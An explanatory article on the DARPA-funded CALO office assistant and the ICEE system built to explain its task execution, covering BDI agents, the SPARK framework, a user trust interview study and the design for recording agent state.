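# Explaining a learning assistant's actions to earn user trust in the CALO project

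## CALO and the problem of an assistant that learns and acts

CALO, short for Cognitive Assistant that Learns and Organizes, was a software assistant for office workers. SRI International, a research institute in Menlo Park, California, led the consortium that began building it in 2003. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, paid for the work. CALO helped its user manage their calendar, email and tasks, carried out errands such as purchases, and changed its behaviour as it learned from the user.

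An assistant of this kind can surprise the person it works for. In 2005 a team from Stanford University and SRI began planning the Integrated Cognitive Explanation Environment (ICEE), a system that would answer users' questions about what CALO was doing and why. Members of the team also interviewed CALO users, and *Toward Establishing Trust in Adaptive Agents* (Glass, McGuinness and Wolverton, 2008) reported what had influenced those users' trust in it.

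### The project and its sponsor

DARPA (2003) announced the first contracts under the programme name Perceptive Assistant that Learns (PAL). SRI's part was called the Cognitive Agent that Learns and Observes (CALO), an acronym that came from the Latin *calonis*, which DARPA translated as "soldier's assistant". "Perceptive" later became "Personalized", and the words behind the acronym CALO also changed. SRI received $22 million for the first phase of a five-year contract, and Carnegie Mellon University received $7 million for a sister project, RADAR, an assistant for busy managers.

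SRI's contract named 20 subcontractors, including Stanford, MIT, Yale and Boeing Phantom Works. Later counts differ slightly. *Explaining Task Processing in Cognitive Assistants That Learn*, the main technical account of ICEE, by McGuinness, Glass and colleagues, gives 22 organisations, while MIT Technology Review's *Software that learns from users* (2007) gives 25 universities and corporations. *Artificial intelligence*, a short history on SRI's website, also gives 22 institutions, with more than 300 researchers and a budget of $150 million over five years, but doesn't make clear whether the money was for CALO alone or for all of PAL.

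David Gunning of DARPA told the military-communications association AFCEA that about half of PAL's funding went to some 20 universities and research centres, and that SRI assembled the advances into one integrated system each year. CALO therefore looked to the user like one assistant, but its components came from many laboratories and used different methods of reasoning, which an explanation system would later have to cover.

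DARPA's own interest was in military staffs. Its programme page, *Personalized Assistant that Learns (PAL)*, describes command centres in which hundreds of staff supported a few decision-makers, and proposes that software assistants could make such centres smaller and more mobile. According to the page, the systems should be able to reason, learn from experience, take instruction, "explain what they are doing", reflect on their experience and cope with surprise. Explanation was part of the sponsor's specification from the start. Trust was a looser requirement. According to the 2003 announcement, the researchers would use the software themselves during development to make sure that it met needs "including privacy, security, and trust". DARPA says that elements of PAL went into the US Army's Command Post of the Future, a system that combines several data feeds in one display. The better-known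 descendant is Siri, which SRI spun out as a company in 2007 and Apple bought in 2010.

SRI's *75 Years of Innovation* lists six functions of CALO for the office worker: organising information, managing tasks, scheduling, preparing information products, acquiring and allocating resources, and observing and mediating interactions. A user could ask it to arrange a meeting, plan a visit, handle an expense claim or register for a conference. The user decided what to delegate, and CALO asked when it needed information or a decision. Users could also change how CALO worked by typing a short instruction, for example to pay a fee by credit card when it fell below some amount. The software would then look for the stored procedure that the instruction affected and propose a change to it. In the 2006 version, calendar changes and emails were real, but purchases and conference registrations were simulated,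 so a mistaken order cost the user nothing.

### Beliefs, intentions and procedures

CALO's central component was a belief-desire-intention (BDI) agent, a kind of program whose terms come from the philosophy of action. According to the documentation of Jadex, a BDI toolkit, the model originated with Michael Bratman, who in 1987 used beliefs, desires and intentions to describe how rational agents come to act. Rao and Georgeff (1995) gave the model a practical software interpreter and described an air-traffic management system built on it, then on trial at Sydney airport.

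In a program, beliefs, desires and intentions are data structures. Beliefs are statements about the world that the program currently treats as true, and they can be incomplete or wrong. Desires are its goals, and intentions are the courses of action it has committed to. The program also has a library of procedures, which are stored recipes for tasks. Each procedure specifies its goal, the conditions that must hold before it can start, its steps and the conditions that end it.

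The program runs in a loop. It updates its beliefs with new information, looks for procedures that serve a current goal and whose starting conditions hold, chooses one to add to its intentions, and carries out the next step. If that step is itself a goal, the program has to find another procedure for it. This creates a hierarchy with the user's request at the top, subtasks below it, and the program's current action at the bottom.

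CALO's tasks ran on a BDI framework called SPARK, the SRI Procedural Agent Realization Kit. In *The SPARK Agent Framework*, Morley and Myers (2004) gave SPARK a formal semantics, a precise definition of what each construct in a procedure does, so that other software could check, generate or repair procedures. A running SPARK agent could also query its own state. An explanation system needs this kind of access, since it could otherwise only guess at the agent's goals and choices. By the time of ICEE, CALO's procedure library included procedures written by people and others that CALO had learned in part or in whole.

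McGuinness and colleagues use one small task as their running example. A user asks the assistant to buy a laptop and supplies a specification. The assistant follows a procedure with three subtasks:

- GetQuotes: obtain three quotes from three different sources.
- GetApproval: have a representative of the approving organisation sign a form.
- SendOrderToPurchasing: send a requisition form to the purchasing department.

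The subtasks run in sequence, and the condition that ends one is typically a condition for starting the next. When the third quote arrives, GetQuotes ends and GetApproval can begin; the signature then ends GetApproval and allows the order to go out. In BDI terms, the laptop purchase is the high-level goal, the three-step recipe is the procedure, and "two quotes have arrived" is a belief. GetApproval is among the assistant's current intentions while it waits for the signature, which may take days.

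### Why replaying the rules was not enough

Expert systems, which encoded a specialist's knowledge as if-then rules, had offered explanations since the 1970s. The standard example is MYCIN, which advised physicians on infectious diseases. *Explanation and dialogue* (Gilbert, 1989) describes how MYCIN's method of reasoning let it produce two kinds of explanation with almost no extra work. MYCIN worked backwards from a possible conclusion to the facts that would support it. If the physician asked "Why?" in response to a question from the program, it displayed the chain of goals it had yet to settle. If the physician asked "How?" about a conclusion, it displayed the rules that had led there, a record of deductions known as a proof trace.

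Gilbert found four faults in these traces as explanations. They followed the structure of the knowledge base, which was often a hard order for a person to understand. They were wordy, including internal arithmetic and repeating the same deduction each time the program made it. They gave minute detail to users who wanted an overview. And they were not adapted to what the user already knew or expected. Knowledge engineers looking for a bad rule could tolerate these faults because, unlike most users, they knew the rules.

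Later systems repaired some of it. Weiner's BLAH, from 1980, removed from the trace whatever it assumed the user to know, broke the remainder into smaller explanations and put them into English. Chari, Gruen and colleagues (2020), in *Foundations of Explainable Knowledge-Enabled Systems*, a survey of the field, describe how MYCIN's successor NEOMYCIN added an explicit account of problem-solving strategy, so that it could explain why it pursued one line of inquiry and not just which rules it had applied. The survey rates systems on seven desirable features and credits MYCIN with three and ICEE with all seven. (One of the survey's authors is Deborah McGuinness, who led the work on ICEE, so the rating is not an independent one.)

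All of these systems explained conclusions, but CALO also took actions. MYCIN had finished its reasoning by the time a physician asked how it had reached a diagnosis, whereas a CALO user could ask about the laptop halfway through the purchase. The most relevant fact might then be something that had not happened, such as an approver not having signed. Gilbert had already noticed that a proof trace handles such questions badly, because it records the rules that fired and omits those that failed to match. Even a fuller record would not be enough, because there are indefinitely many reasons why something has not happened, and most are irrelevant. For example, a laptop might remain unordered because the approver is on holiday, but the existence of an approval requirement is also a reason, and a less useful one to report. An agent with explicit procedures has some advantage here, since a procedure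 such as GetApproval specifies what would end it.

Besides running procedures, CALO also made deductions, worked out schedules under constraints and learned. Answering a single question from the user could involve several of these. To explain why the assistant is seeking approval for a particular laptop, an explainer might need the steps of the procedure, a deduction that the machine meets the specification, and the web pages from which the prices came. McGuinness and colleagues observe that earlier research had explained deductions at length and task execution a little, but had not treated the two, along with the sources of information, in a single framework. On explaining actions, they cite a module by Johnson (1994) that reconstructed the situation in which an agent had made a decision, then varied it hypothetically to find which features had been critical. Another, by Schulman and Hayes-Roth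 (1988), explained actions from an agent's control plan, so it helps only where the agent has such a plan, and CALO did not.

Because CALO learned, its procedures could change during ordinary use, whereas an expert system's rules stayed the same until an engineer edited them. CALO might buy a laptop one way in March and another way in April, and an explanation that was correct for the first purchase would then be wrong for the second. McGuinness and colleagues therefore wanted an assistant to be able to explain what had changed and why, as well as what it was doing.

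Learning probably raises the demand for explanations too. Gilbert argues that, outside settings such as examinations and courts, people mainly want explanations after an "expectation failure", when something happens that they did not foresee or cannot account for. A program that changes its own procedures will cause more of these failures than a fixed one. Gilbert also reports that people in the studies of his day rarely asked computers for explanations, even when a human was secretly playing the computer. One of several possible reasons he gives is that users had learned not to expect a useful answer. Users may therefore have needed explanations they did not ask for, but their low rate of asking also suggests that a good explanation system may go unused.

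### Trust, transparency and provenance

The case for ICEE rested on trust. Huang and Fox, who set out to formalise trust in logic, divide it into three parts. *Expectancy* is what one party expects of another, such as valid information or competent action. *Belief* is the conviction, based on some evidence of competence and goodwill, that the expectation will hold. *Willingness to be vulnerable* is the readiness to rely on that belief in a particular situation and bear the consequences if it is mistaken.

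In the laptop example, the user expects three genuine quotes at current prices, believes the assistant has obtained them, perhaps because earlier purchases went well, and passes the form on for signature without opening the vendors' pages. This third part, willingness to be vulnerable, can be absent when the other two are present. Someone may think the quotes are very likely correct and still check every one. Willingness to be vulnerable is visible in what people do, while an interview or questionnaire mostly captures belief.

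The CALO researchers used *transparency* to mean a user's ability to see what the system is doing and how it reached a result. Chari and colleagues use the word only for general information about a system, such as its capabilities and training data, and call the account of a specific result "explainability". The CALO researchers were mostly concerned with the specific result or action the user was looking at.

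*Provenance* is where a piece of information or a procedure came from, together with what is known about that source. For a quote, it includes the vendor and the date. For the purchasing procedure, it includes who wrote it, or the instruction or demonstration from which CALO learned it. An assistant can be transparent about its steps without showing provenance. It could display every step of the purchase but omit that one price came from a two-year-old page, which would leave the user with a poor basis for approving the order.

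Trust can also be too high. *Calibrated trust* is reliance that matches the system's actual reliability. Users get little help from a dependable assistant if they recheck everything it does, and they will eventually approve a bad order if they never check an unreliable one. An explanation that reveals the two-year-old price succeeds by this standard, even though it lowers the user's trust in that purchase.

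The ICEE papers do not always separate higher trust from better-calibrated trust. McGuinness and colleagues write in their abstract that an assistant must "instill trust in the user", and later describe explanations as support for the user's "trust evaluation process". An experiment can show that explanations instil trust by finding that users trust the assistant more after reading them, but a plausible but false story might have the same effect. Showing that explanations calibrate trust requires testing cases in which the assistant is wrong and finding that users rely on it less in those cases than when it is right. Explanations can do this dependably only if they are faithful, meaning that they report what actually produced the assistant's behaviour.

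## Why CALO's users did not trust it

The people Glass and colleagues interviewed mostly distrusted CALO because they could not see how it reached its results or what information it used. They also found it hard to use, felt that it ignored their instructions, and would rely on it only if they could check its work. The study aimed to find out what users believed affected their trust in a complex assistant and which questions, if any, they would want to ask it.

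### How the team ran the study

All 14 participants, twelve men and two women, worked at SRI. Ten used CALO for about two weeks and four for about a day. McGuinness and colleagues describe the ten longer-term users as varied in age, background and experience with CALO. One was an active developer who knew the system's algorithms, and at least one had never heard of the project. Several of the 14 had built parts of CALO, so they may have forgiven faults they knew about, or noticed faults that an ordinary office worker would miss.

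The participants used CALO as part of a separate test, which measured its learning. Every year, after a user had worked with CALO for some time, evaluators asked it 153 questions, mostly about what it had learned of that user's life. They wanted to know how much of its score came from learning during use and how much from knowledge that developers had built in. Participants worked through scripted tasks, so they often asked CALO for things they did not personally need.

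Yorke-Smith (2018), a member of the CALO team, later criticised this way of testing. His paper *Evaluating a Knowledge-Based Scheduling Assistant* summarised six years of work on PTIME, CALO's meeting scheduler. He writes that evaluation concentrated "almost exclusively on the technology", in a controlled setting that imitated a period of real use. Looking back, he and his co-authors thought the project had paid too little attention to whether the technology was useful and usable. They also concluded that researchers have to test a system in ordinary use when a laboratory cannot reproduce what affects people's behaviour.

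A participant who follows a script to order a laptop loses nothing if the wrong one arrives. They can judge whether CALO is competent, but they have little chance to show the willingness to be vulnerable that Huang and Fox count as part of trust. The study is therefore probably better evidence of what people believed about CALO than of how far they would have relied on it at work.

After using the system, each participant answered 40 questions in a structured interview. Eleven were ratings on a five-point scale and 29 were open-ended. A fixed script made it possible to compare participants, and the open-ended questions let them raise their own concerns. Ratings from 14 people can't support much statistical analysis, so most of the study's value is in what the participants said.

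The researchers grouped these comments into eight recurring themes. Two, the questions users wanted to ask and the level of detail they wanted in reply, concern the form explanations should take. The other six are usability, being ignored, transparency, provenance, mismatched expectations, and autonomy and verification. Grouping the comments took judgement, and because the researchers were also building an explanation system, they may have been quicker to interpret a complaint as a request for explanation.

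McGuinness and colleagues report that participants also knew before they started that they would be asked about trust and understanding. Knowing this may have helped them remember puzzling incidents, but it probably also made them look for some. The interviews are therefore better evidence of what confused people about CALO than of how often an ordinary user would stop to wonder about it. This matters because Gilbert had found that people seldom asked computers for explanations unprompted.

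The first published results, in two 2007 versions of the main ICEE paper, cover only the ten longer-term users. They highlight transparency and provenance as two factors that many of these users thought would build trust. The 2008 study covers all 14 participants and all eight themes. Because the 14 include the original ten, the 2008 study's agreement with the 2007 results is not independent confirmation.

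### A prototype that seemed not to listen

CALO was a research prototype with bugs, and its usability affected how much people trusted it. According to Yorke-Smith, it was not obvious at the start of the project how robust and usable the software had to be before anyone could evaluate it properly. Some ordinary features had to work for the system to have anything to learn from.

It is reasonable for users to trust a system less when they encounter bugs. If a window freezes while CALO is collecting quotes, the user can't tell whether the fault affects only the display or has also damaged the order, and most people would trust the order less afterwards. However, this makes the interviews hard to interpret, because they recorded opinions of CALO as a whole. One lesson from PTIME was that evaluating a whole system can give a misleading picture of one component. A participant with a low opinion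 of CALO might have had trouble with only its calendar or only its interface, and might have trusted the task-running part in a better product.

It also limits what explanation could be expected to achieve. Telling a user why a program crashed may reduce their annoyance, but a repair would help more. Glass and colleagues nevertheless conclude that explanation could address most of the trust concerns users raised. That claim depends partly on how many of the usability complaints were really about not understanding the system. Some probably were, since every participant called transparency a major factor in usability.

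Users also complained that CALO ignored them, because they gave it their preferences and then saw it behave as though they had not. This is worse than an ordinary mistake in an assistant that is supposed to learn from its user, because the user has tried to prevent it. The problem could also grow over time, since people who think CALO ignores their preferences have little reason to keep supplying them, which leaves CALO with less to learn from.

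Yorke-Smith's description of PTIME suggests how an assistant could give this impression while working as intended. A user might type "next tues afternoon with nigel and kim". PTIME treated each part of the request as a *soft constraint*, a condition it tried to satisfy but could relax if no schedule met them all. It could relax the time, the place and even the list of participants. PTIME then typically displayed ten candidate schedules, mixing those it ranked highest with others chosen for variety, and some might involve moving meetings already in the calendar. When the user picked one, PTIME took the choice as evidence of the user's preferences and updated its model.

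A user who has asked for the afternoon might therefore see a morning slot for any of these reasons:

- Nobody's afternoon was free, so PTIME relaxed the condition.
- The morning slot was one of the options included for variety.
- The user's earlier choices had favoured mornings, and the model gave them some weight.
- PTIME had misread or lost the request.

CALO ignored the user's request only in the last of these cases, but all four produce the same slot on the screen. The comparison is only suggestive, since the participants may have been complaining about other parts of CALO. Still, it shows why a list of better results might not have satisfied them. A brief note that Kim was busy all afternoon would show the user that CALO had registered the request and why it had not followed it. In the third case, the user would also need a way to correct the model.

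### Hidden reasoning and unknown sources

Transparency was the concern participants raised most clearly, with ten of the 14 (71%) naming it first when asked what would build their trust in CALO. With so small a sample, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 45% to 88%, even if the participants had been a random sample of office workers. They were colleagues at the institute building the system, so the figure is best read as showing that the concern was common among these users.

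According to the 2007 papers, the ten longer-term users mistrusted the results of CALO's actions when its reasoning was not apparent. Even when a result looked reasonable, they tried to verify it, because they feared that it might be "anecdotal or based on inappropriate information". The worry about anecdotes makes sense because a system that learns can generalize from too few examples. CALO might infer from two afternoon meetings that its user liked afternoons, when both were scheduled then by chance. A suggestion based on that inference could look sensible, and might even be right, but the user would have no reason to expect the next one to be right.

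According to McGuinness and colleagues, most users were wary of CALO's opacity, whatever their technical background or familiarity with the system. Even experts could have this problem, because knowing how an algorithm works is different from knowing what it did on a particular occasion. A developer who understood exactly how CALO ranked vendors would still not know which vendors it had found on Tuesday, or whether a procedure it had learned the week before had changed the ranking. CALO also combined components from more than 20 organisations, so a developer who knew one part well could be close to a novice in the others.

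Provenance was the other common concern. Many of the same users said they could not decide whether to trust a result because they did not know what source information CALO had used.

Users reported that if CALO explained its sources, they could trust its results with little or no further verification. They may have meant that they would judge each result by its source, accepting a price from the vendor's current page and rejecting one from an old catalogue. Provenance would then make checking easier and their trust more accurate. Alternatively, any named source might have reassured them, and they would then have stopped checking good and bad results alike. People asked to predict their own behaviour will naturally describe the more careful version, so we can't tell from the interviews which would have happened.

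The participants were also predicting the effect of features they had probably not used. The team chose ICEE's first kinds of explanation partly from the early interviews, so the ten longer-term users could not have tried that set beforehand. The study had no comparison group, such as users of the same version of CALO with explanations added. Its evidence for transparency and provenance is that users missed them and expected them to help.

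### Bad data that looked like bad reasoning

When CALO gave a wrong answer, users tended to conclude that its reasoning was deeply flawed, though the cause was often missing or incorrect data. Glass and colleagues found that, because of this misdiagnosis, users could lose much of their trust in CALO after a single wrong answer.

When CALO makes a mistake, the user needs to know the cause to judge which of its other results to doubt. Suppose CALO recommends the most expensive of three laptops as the cheapest. If it compared the prices wrongly, the user should doubt every comparison it makes, including those for flights and conference fees. If it compared them correctly but used an old page on which that laptop was on sale, the user should doubt prices from that page, and perhaps from other old pages, but has no new reason to doubt CALO's ability to compare prices.

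Some invented figures show how much explaining an error can affect a user's trust. Suppose a user thinks there is a 10% chance that CALO's reasoning is seriously flawed. A flawed CALO would be wrong half the time, and a sound one 5% of the time because of occasional bad data. Before seeing any results, the user should expect about 10% of answers to be wrong. After a single unexplained error, Bayes' rule raises the probability of flawed reasoning from 10% to about 53%, and the user should now expect about 29% of answers to be wrong. If the user instead learns that the error came from an outdated page, and such pages turn up equally often whether the reasoning is sound or flawed, the probability of flawed reasoning stays at 10%.

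Users who lost much of their trust after one error were not necessarily being unreasonable. They could see the wrong answer but not its cause, so as far as they knew, the fault could be anywhere in the system. They were mistaken about facts that CALO had not shown them.

This is the study's best argument for explaining sources, because a specific piece of information would correct a specific false belief. A faithful explanation would also reveal when a comparison really was faulty.

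The users' harsher view, that CALO's judgement was poor, may have had some merit even where the immediate cause was a bad record. Noticing that information is missing or stale is arguably part of reasoning. A human assistant who ordered a laptop from a two-year-old price list would still be blamed if they had added up the figures correctly, because checking the date is part of the job.

### Expectations that CALO did not meet

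Participants' expectations of CALO did not always match what it could do, and this damaged their trust. In Huang and Fox's terms, this is a problem with *expectancy*, which comes before any evidence about performance. The same behaviour can confirm one person's trust and destroy another's if they started with different ideas of what CALO was for.

Users find it unusually hard to form the right expectations of an assistant that learns. People who correct a colleague once expect the colleague to apply the correction to similar cases. A program might need several examples, or might apply the correction only to tasks of exactly the same kind. Users who expect it to learn like a colleague will think it has failed to learn, even if it is learning at the rate its designers intended.

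Yorke-Smith notes that PTIME became more useful as it learned more about its user, which means it was least useful to new users. The four participants who had CALO for about a day could have seen little of the improvement. The other ten had a better chance because they had it for two weeks, but that is still a short time to get used to an assistant meant to adapt to someone over months or years.

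People normally correct their expectations of a system by watching how it performs. McGuinness and colleagues observe that trust in a system usually takes a series of good experiences over a long period, and that this is harder with an adaptive agent because it is complex and constantly changing. If CALO handles ten purchases well and then learns a new way of making purchases, those ten successes are weaker evidence about the eleventh, and the user may not know that anything has changed. The user needs to hear about the change before relying on CALO's past record, and needs an explanation if the purchase goes wrong.

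Of the themes considered here, this one most strongly supports measures other than explaining individual actions. Telling users plainly at the outset what CALO could do, how much evidence it needed to learn something and where it was likely to fail might have prevented some of their disappointment.

### Trust that depended on checking

Participants said that they trusted CALO between 25% and 60% of the time. Nearly all of them said their trust depended on being able to check what it had done and override it. Glass and colleagues classify this condition under autonomy and verification.

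The percentages are hard to interpret on their own. A person who says "half the time" may accept every second result, trust CALO with half of its tasks, or feel moderately confident in general. The condition is more informative, because people who rely on an assistant only when they can inspect and reverse its work keep their vulnerability small. By Huang and Fox's definition, these users trusted CALO less than their percentages suggest.

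Users were most reluctant to let CALO take actions that changed the world, such as buying something with a credit card. This makes sense if we compare the time it takes to check an action with the time it takes to undo a mistake. Suppose a check takes five minutes and always catches a mistake. If a wrong calendar entry takes 20 minutes to fix, checking every entry saves time only when more than one in four is wrong. If a mistaken purchase takes eight hours of phone calls and paperwork to undo, checking every purchase saves time when more than about one in a hundred is wrong. A user could reasonably let an assistant that makes mistakes 10% of the time edit the calendar unchecked, but should check every purchase.

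This reluctance may have been partly hypothetical for purchases. The 2006 version of CALO simulated purchases. If participants used that version or a similar one, they were saying what they would let CALO do with a real card, without having had to make that decision. Their attitude to emails and calendar changes, which were real, would then be better grounded in experience.

It is also unclear whether users trusted CALO too little. For a prototype with many bugs, trust of 25% to 60% might have been about right, or even generous, depending on how often CALO was correct on the same kinds of task. Low trust concerns developers because it limits adoption, and Glass and colleagues warn that people will hardly use such agents as assistants without it. For users, the sensible aim is to make checks quick and easy, and to drop them where the assistant has proved reliable.

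An explanation could let the user check a laptop order by showing the quotes, their dates and the rule CALO used to choose between them. But to override the order, the user needs a chance to stop it before the money is spent. CALO would therefore need to pause during the purchase and wait for consent, and the users' reluctance suggests that it should do so just before the first step that is hard to reverse.

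### Which came first, the interviews or ICEE

In August 2008, Glass, McGuinness and colleagues, in *Trustable Task Processing Systems*, presented their explanation work "as motivated by the results of the trust study". A reader might infer that the team asked users what they needed and then designed ICEE to provide it. The earlier papers give a different sequence:

- In 2005, members of the team wrote a plan for explaining CALO's tasks. It already contained a list of the kinds of question that users might ask and ways of answering them.
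- In 2006, Glass and McGuinness wrote a technical report on *introspective predicates*, the queries through which ICEE would get information from the system running CALO's tasks.
- By March 2007, the team had interviewed the ten longer-term users. The initial results refined the list of questions and helped to decide which methods of explanation the team built first.
- Later in 2007, McGuinness, Glass and colleagues, in *A Categorization of Explanation Questions for Task Processing Systems*, published a classification of the questions, with alternative ways of answering each type.
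- In January 2008, the study of all 14 participants appeared.

The interviews therefore influenced ICEE, but the team had decided to build an explanation system before conducting them. In the March 2007 paper, McGuinness and colleagues write that they started by listing and classifying explanations, and that the trust study "further motivated and refined" the result. The word "motivated" in the 2008 abstract is accurate for the team's choice of priorities but misleading if taken to cover the whole design.

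The sequence affects how strongly the study supports ICEE. The team had spent more than a year on explanation before it went to users and asked, among other things, what they would like to have explained. The researchers did allow for the answer "nothing", since their stated aim was to learn which questions users would ask, "if any". But participants who are asked about understanding are likely to talk about it. A team that had come to the same users with a plan for better testing or an undo button might have drawn out more comments about bugs and control.

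Users could have contradicted the plan, however, and mostly did not. Ten of the 14 put transparency first, and many said, without having seen ICEE's answers, that they needed to know CALO's sources. Some of their requests were also hard to design for. To tell a user that a price was out of date, or that a procedure had changed since the last purchase, ICEE would need records of sources, conditions and past decisions that an assistant built only to carry out tasks might not keep.

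## How the system recorded what the assistant was doing

ICEE collected records by querying SPARK, the component that ran CALO's tasks, while a task was under way. It saved the answers in a database and used them to explain tasks. If SPARK could not answer a query, ICEE could not include the missing fact in an explanation.

### From the user's question to the running agent

ICEE displayed the tasks and subtasks in progress, and the user could start a dialogue by choosing one of several supported types of question. Suppose a user asks why the assistant is doing GetQuotes, the first step of the laptop purchase. In the design that McGuinness and colleagues describe, the request takes this route:

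1. The collaboration agent, the part of CALO that dealt with the user, passes the question in a structured form to the *explanation dispatcher*.
2. The dispatcher chooses an explainer according to the type of question. Questions about tasks go to the Task Manager explainer.
3. This explainer instructs the *wrapper*, a program closely tied to SPARK, to gather information about the task.
4. The wrapper queries SPARK and stores the answers in the *task state database*.
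5. A justification generator uses the database to build a proof-like record of why the assistant is doing the task.
6. The explainer selects the part of this record that best fits the question, and the dispatcher returns it to the collaboration agent for display.

The user might then read that GetQuotes is one step in buying the laptop.

Users could ask the dispatcher all their questions, although different parts of CALO held the answers. The design includes separate explainers for CALO's stored knowledge and for its constraint reasoner, the kind of component that works out schedules. A user who asks why a meeting is on Tuesday morning doesn't need to know which explainer to use.

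ICEE could reuse a justification it had already built instead of going through every step each time. This saved work, but the reused justification could be out of date. If the third quote had arrived since ICEE built the justification, the user might read that the assistant was still waiting for it. McGuinness and colleagues don't say how ICEE decided when a justification was too old to reuse.

### Three kinds of query

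The wrapper got its information through introspective predicates. In logic, a predicate expresses a property or a relation, such as "x wrote procedure y". Leaving x or y open turns it into a query. Suppose the purchasing procedure is named BuyLaptop. A query that fills in BuyLaptop for y and leaves x open should return the author's name. The predicates are "introspective" because the program uses them to answer queries about itself.

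The 2007 papers sort the predicates into three families, according to how the information depends on the running of a task.

*Basic procedure information* covers facts that don't depend on when or how the assistant carries out the task. For the laptop, these include the three subtasks, their order and the conditions for starting and ending each one. They also include the procedure's provenance, meaning who wrote it or how CALO learned it. McGuinness and colleagues call this information "relatively stable", a sensible qualification because an assistant that learns may change its procedures.

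The system begins recording *execution information* when a task starts. While GetQuotes is running, this might include the start time and the two quotes received so far. It also includes the history of completed tasks, so a user could ask about the quotes after the assistant had moved on to GetApproval.

*Projection information* covers steps the assistant has not yet taken and alternatives to choices it has already made. It might show that GetApproval comes next, or that the assistant could have ordered from a regular supplier instead of collecting three quotes.

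Projection is probably the hardest family to support. SPARK could check its current state to report that two quotes had arrived, but when GetQuotes will finish depends on a vendor. The later steps may also be uncertain, because a BDI agent often chooses a procedure for a subtask only when it reaches that subtask. For example, the assistant's plan may include getting approval without specifying whether to send the form by email or on paper.

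To explain why the assistant passed over an alternative, the system also needs a record of the conditions at the time. Suppose that on Monday the regular supplier has the laptop in stock but charges too much, so the assistant collects quotes elsewhere. By Thursday the supplier has sold out. If the user then asks why the assistant did not order from that supplier, a program that checks only the current conditions may give the plausible but false answer that the laptop was out of stock.

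Many questions need facts from more than one family. To explain why GetQuotes is unfinished, ICEE needs both the condition that ends it (basic procedure information) and the number of quotes so far (execution information).

Morley and Myers gave SPARK the ability to query its own state so that developers could control agents in more sophisticated ways. ICEE's wrapper used SPARK introspective predicates that McGuinness and colleagues call "expanded", which suggests that the original features did not provide everything needed for explanations.

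### Taking a snapshot

The wrapper used these predicates to record SPARK's current state and the earlier decisions that led to it. It started with what the assistant was doing and worked back to the reasons.

In the laptop example, the wrapper first queries SPARK for its current intentions, which include GetQuotes. It then retrieves the *procedure instance* (a single run of a procedure with its own values) that led to that intention. BuyLaptop is the general procedure for buying a laptop, and BuyLaptop-1 might be the run for this user and specification. The wrapper also retrieves the preconditions that held before SPARK could run the procedure, one of which might be that the user had supplied a specification.

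BuyLaptop-1 has its own reason, the intention to buy the laptop. The wrapper therefore repeats its queries one level up, using the answer at each level as the subject of the next query, until it reaches the user's original request. The resulting chain links the assistant's current step to that request.

The table below shows what the database might hold when two of the three quotes have arrived. The entries are invented, but McGuinness and colleagues say that the wrapper queried, or the database recorded, each of the relationships.

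| Relationship | Illustrative entry during GetQuotes |
|---|---|
| Procedure behind each procedure instance | BuyLaptop-1 is a run of BuyLaptop; GetQuotes-1 is a run of GetQuotes |
| Procedure instance behind each intention | BuyLaptop-1 led to the intention to get quotes |
| Variables and their values | In BuyLaptop-1, the specification is the one the user supplied; in GetQuotes-1, the quotes are $1,450 from vendor A and $1,520 from vendor B |
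| Preconditions met | The user had supplied a specification |
| Termination conditions satisfied | Each quote comes from a different source |
| Termination conditions not satisfied | Three quotes have arrived |

The last row shows a condition that does not yet hold, a kind of fact that expert systems' proof traces omitted. The list of such conditions is short because the database recorded only those that the procedure specified.

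This gives the user accurate but sometimes shallow answers. ICEE can report that GetQuotes is unfinished because the third quote has not arrived, but not that vendor C's sales office is closed for the week, unless some part of CALO has that information and ICEE can access it.

All the facts in a snapshot come from one point in the process, so they are consistent with each other. SPARK keeps working while ICEE prepares its answer. Querying SPARK throughout that time could produce an explanation in which GetQuotes is both running and finished, if a quote arrived halfway through. However, the facts in a snapshot start to go out of date as soon as the wrapper has collected them.

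The wrapper extracted only the parts of SPARK's intention structure relevant to the current intentions. For example, a conference registration that ended last week would be irrelevant to the current purchase, so answering a question about it would depend on the history that SPARK had kept.

### A SPARK wrapper and a general schema

McGuinness and colleagues had three criteria for the wrapper and the *action schema*, the layout that determines what kinds of things and relationships the database can store.

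The first was *salience*, meaning that the wrapper should collect information likely to meet a user's needs. SPARK's intentions meet this criterion, while details of how it manages computer memory presumably don't. Applying the criterion means predicting users' questions. The team had a list of likely questions, but a user could still want a fact that nobody had thought to collect.

The second was *reusability*. Other parts of an assistant also need to reason about actions, and the team wanted them to use the same information. Examples include procedure learning and state estimation, which means working out what situation the agent is in. The database could also help developers archive the agent's activity. A record with several uses is easier to justify than one that serves only the users who ask for explanations, since there might be few of them.

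The third was *generality*, meaning that the schema should be able to describe actions in many kinds of agent, including production systems, which choose actions by matching if-then rules against the current situation, and *blackboard systems*. In a blackboard system, separate modules share a data store called the blackboard. Each module can contribute when the data it needs appear there, and a control component selects which module acts next.

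McGuinness and colleagues match the schema's terms with those of BB\*, a family of blackboard architectures, to show that the schema could cover such a system. A procedure corresponds to a module, called a "knowledge source". A procedure instance corresponds to a "Knowledge Source Activation Record", which represents a module's activation in a particular situation. In a blackboard version of the laptop purchase, the module that collects prices would be a knowledge source. When the user's specification appeared on the blackboard, the system would create an activation record for using that module on this purchase.

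The wrapper, by contrast, was specific to SPARK because it depended on how SPARK represented its intentions and how they could be queried. It translated this information into the general schema, so the later parts of ICEE never interacted with SPARK directly. According to McGuinness and colleagues, explaining a different task system would require a new wrapper but no changes to the justifications or the explanation strategies.

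Suppose developers want ten explanation methods to work with three task systems. If each method reads each system directly, they have to write 30 versions. With a common schema, they write three wrappers and ten methods, or 13 pieces of software. The advantage grows with the number of systems. With SPARK alone, the schema is an extra layer that becomes useful only if someone later adds another system.

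There was little early evidence that designing for reuse would be worthwhile. In 2007 the team was designing a similar explanation architecture for GILA, the Generalized Integrated Learning Architecture, another DARPA-funded system. McGuinness and colleagues reported that initial indications supported their hypothesis about reuse, but noted that the programme was at an early stage. Glass's Stanford doctoral thesis, *Explanation of adaptive systems* (2011), later presented the framework as usable for a variety of computational tasks with a single representation. This kind of reuse requires a shared representation, but the amount of work in each new wrapper also matters.

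Even when two systems' terms match, the systems may not hold the same information. SPARK's intentions form a hierarchy, so the wrapper can trace GetQuotes up to the laptop purchase. A blackboard module may act just because suitable data have appeared. Its activation record would show what triggered it, but the system might not store a higher goal that explains what the action was for. In that case, the wrapper would have to leave the general schema's place for that goal empty.

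### What the agent does not expose

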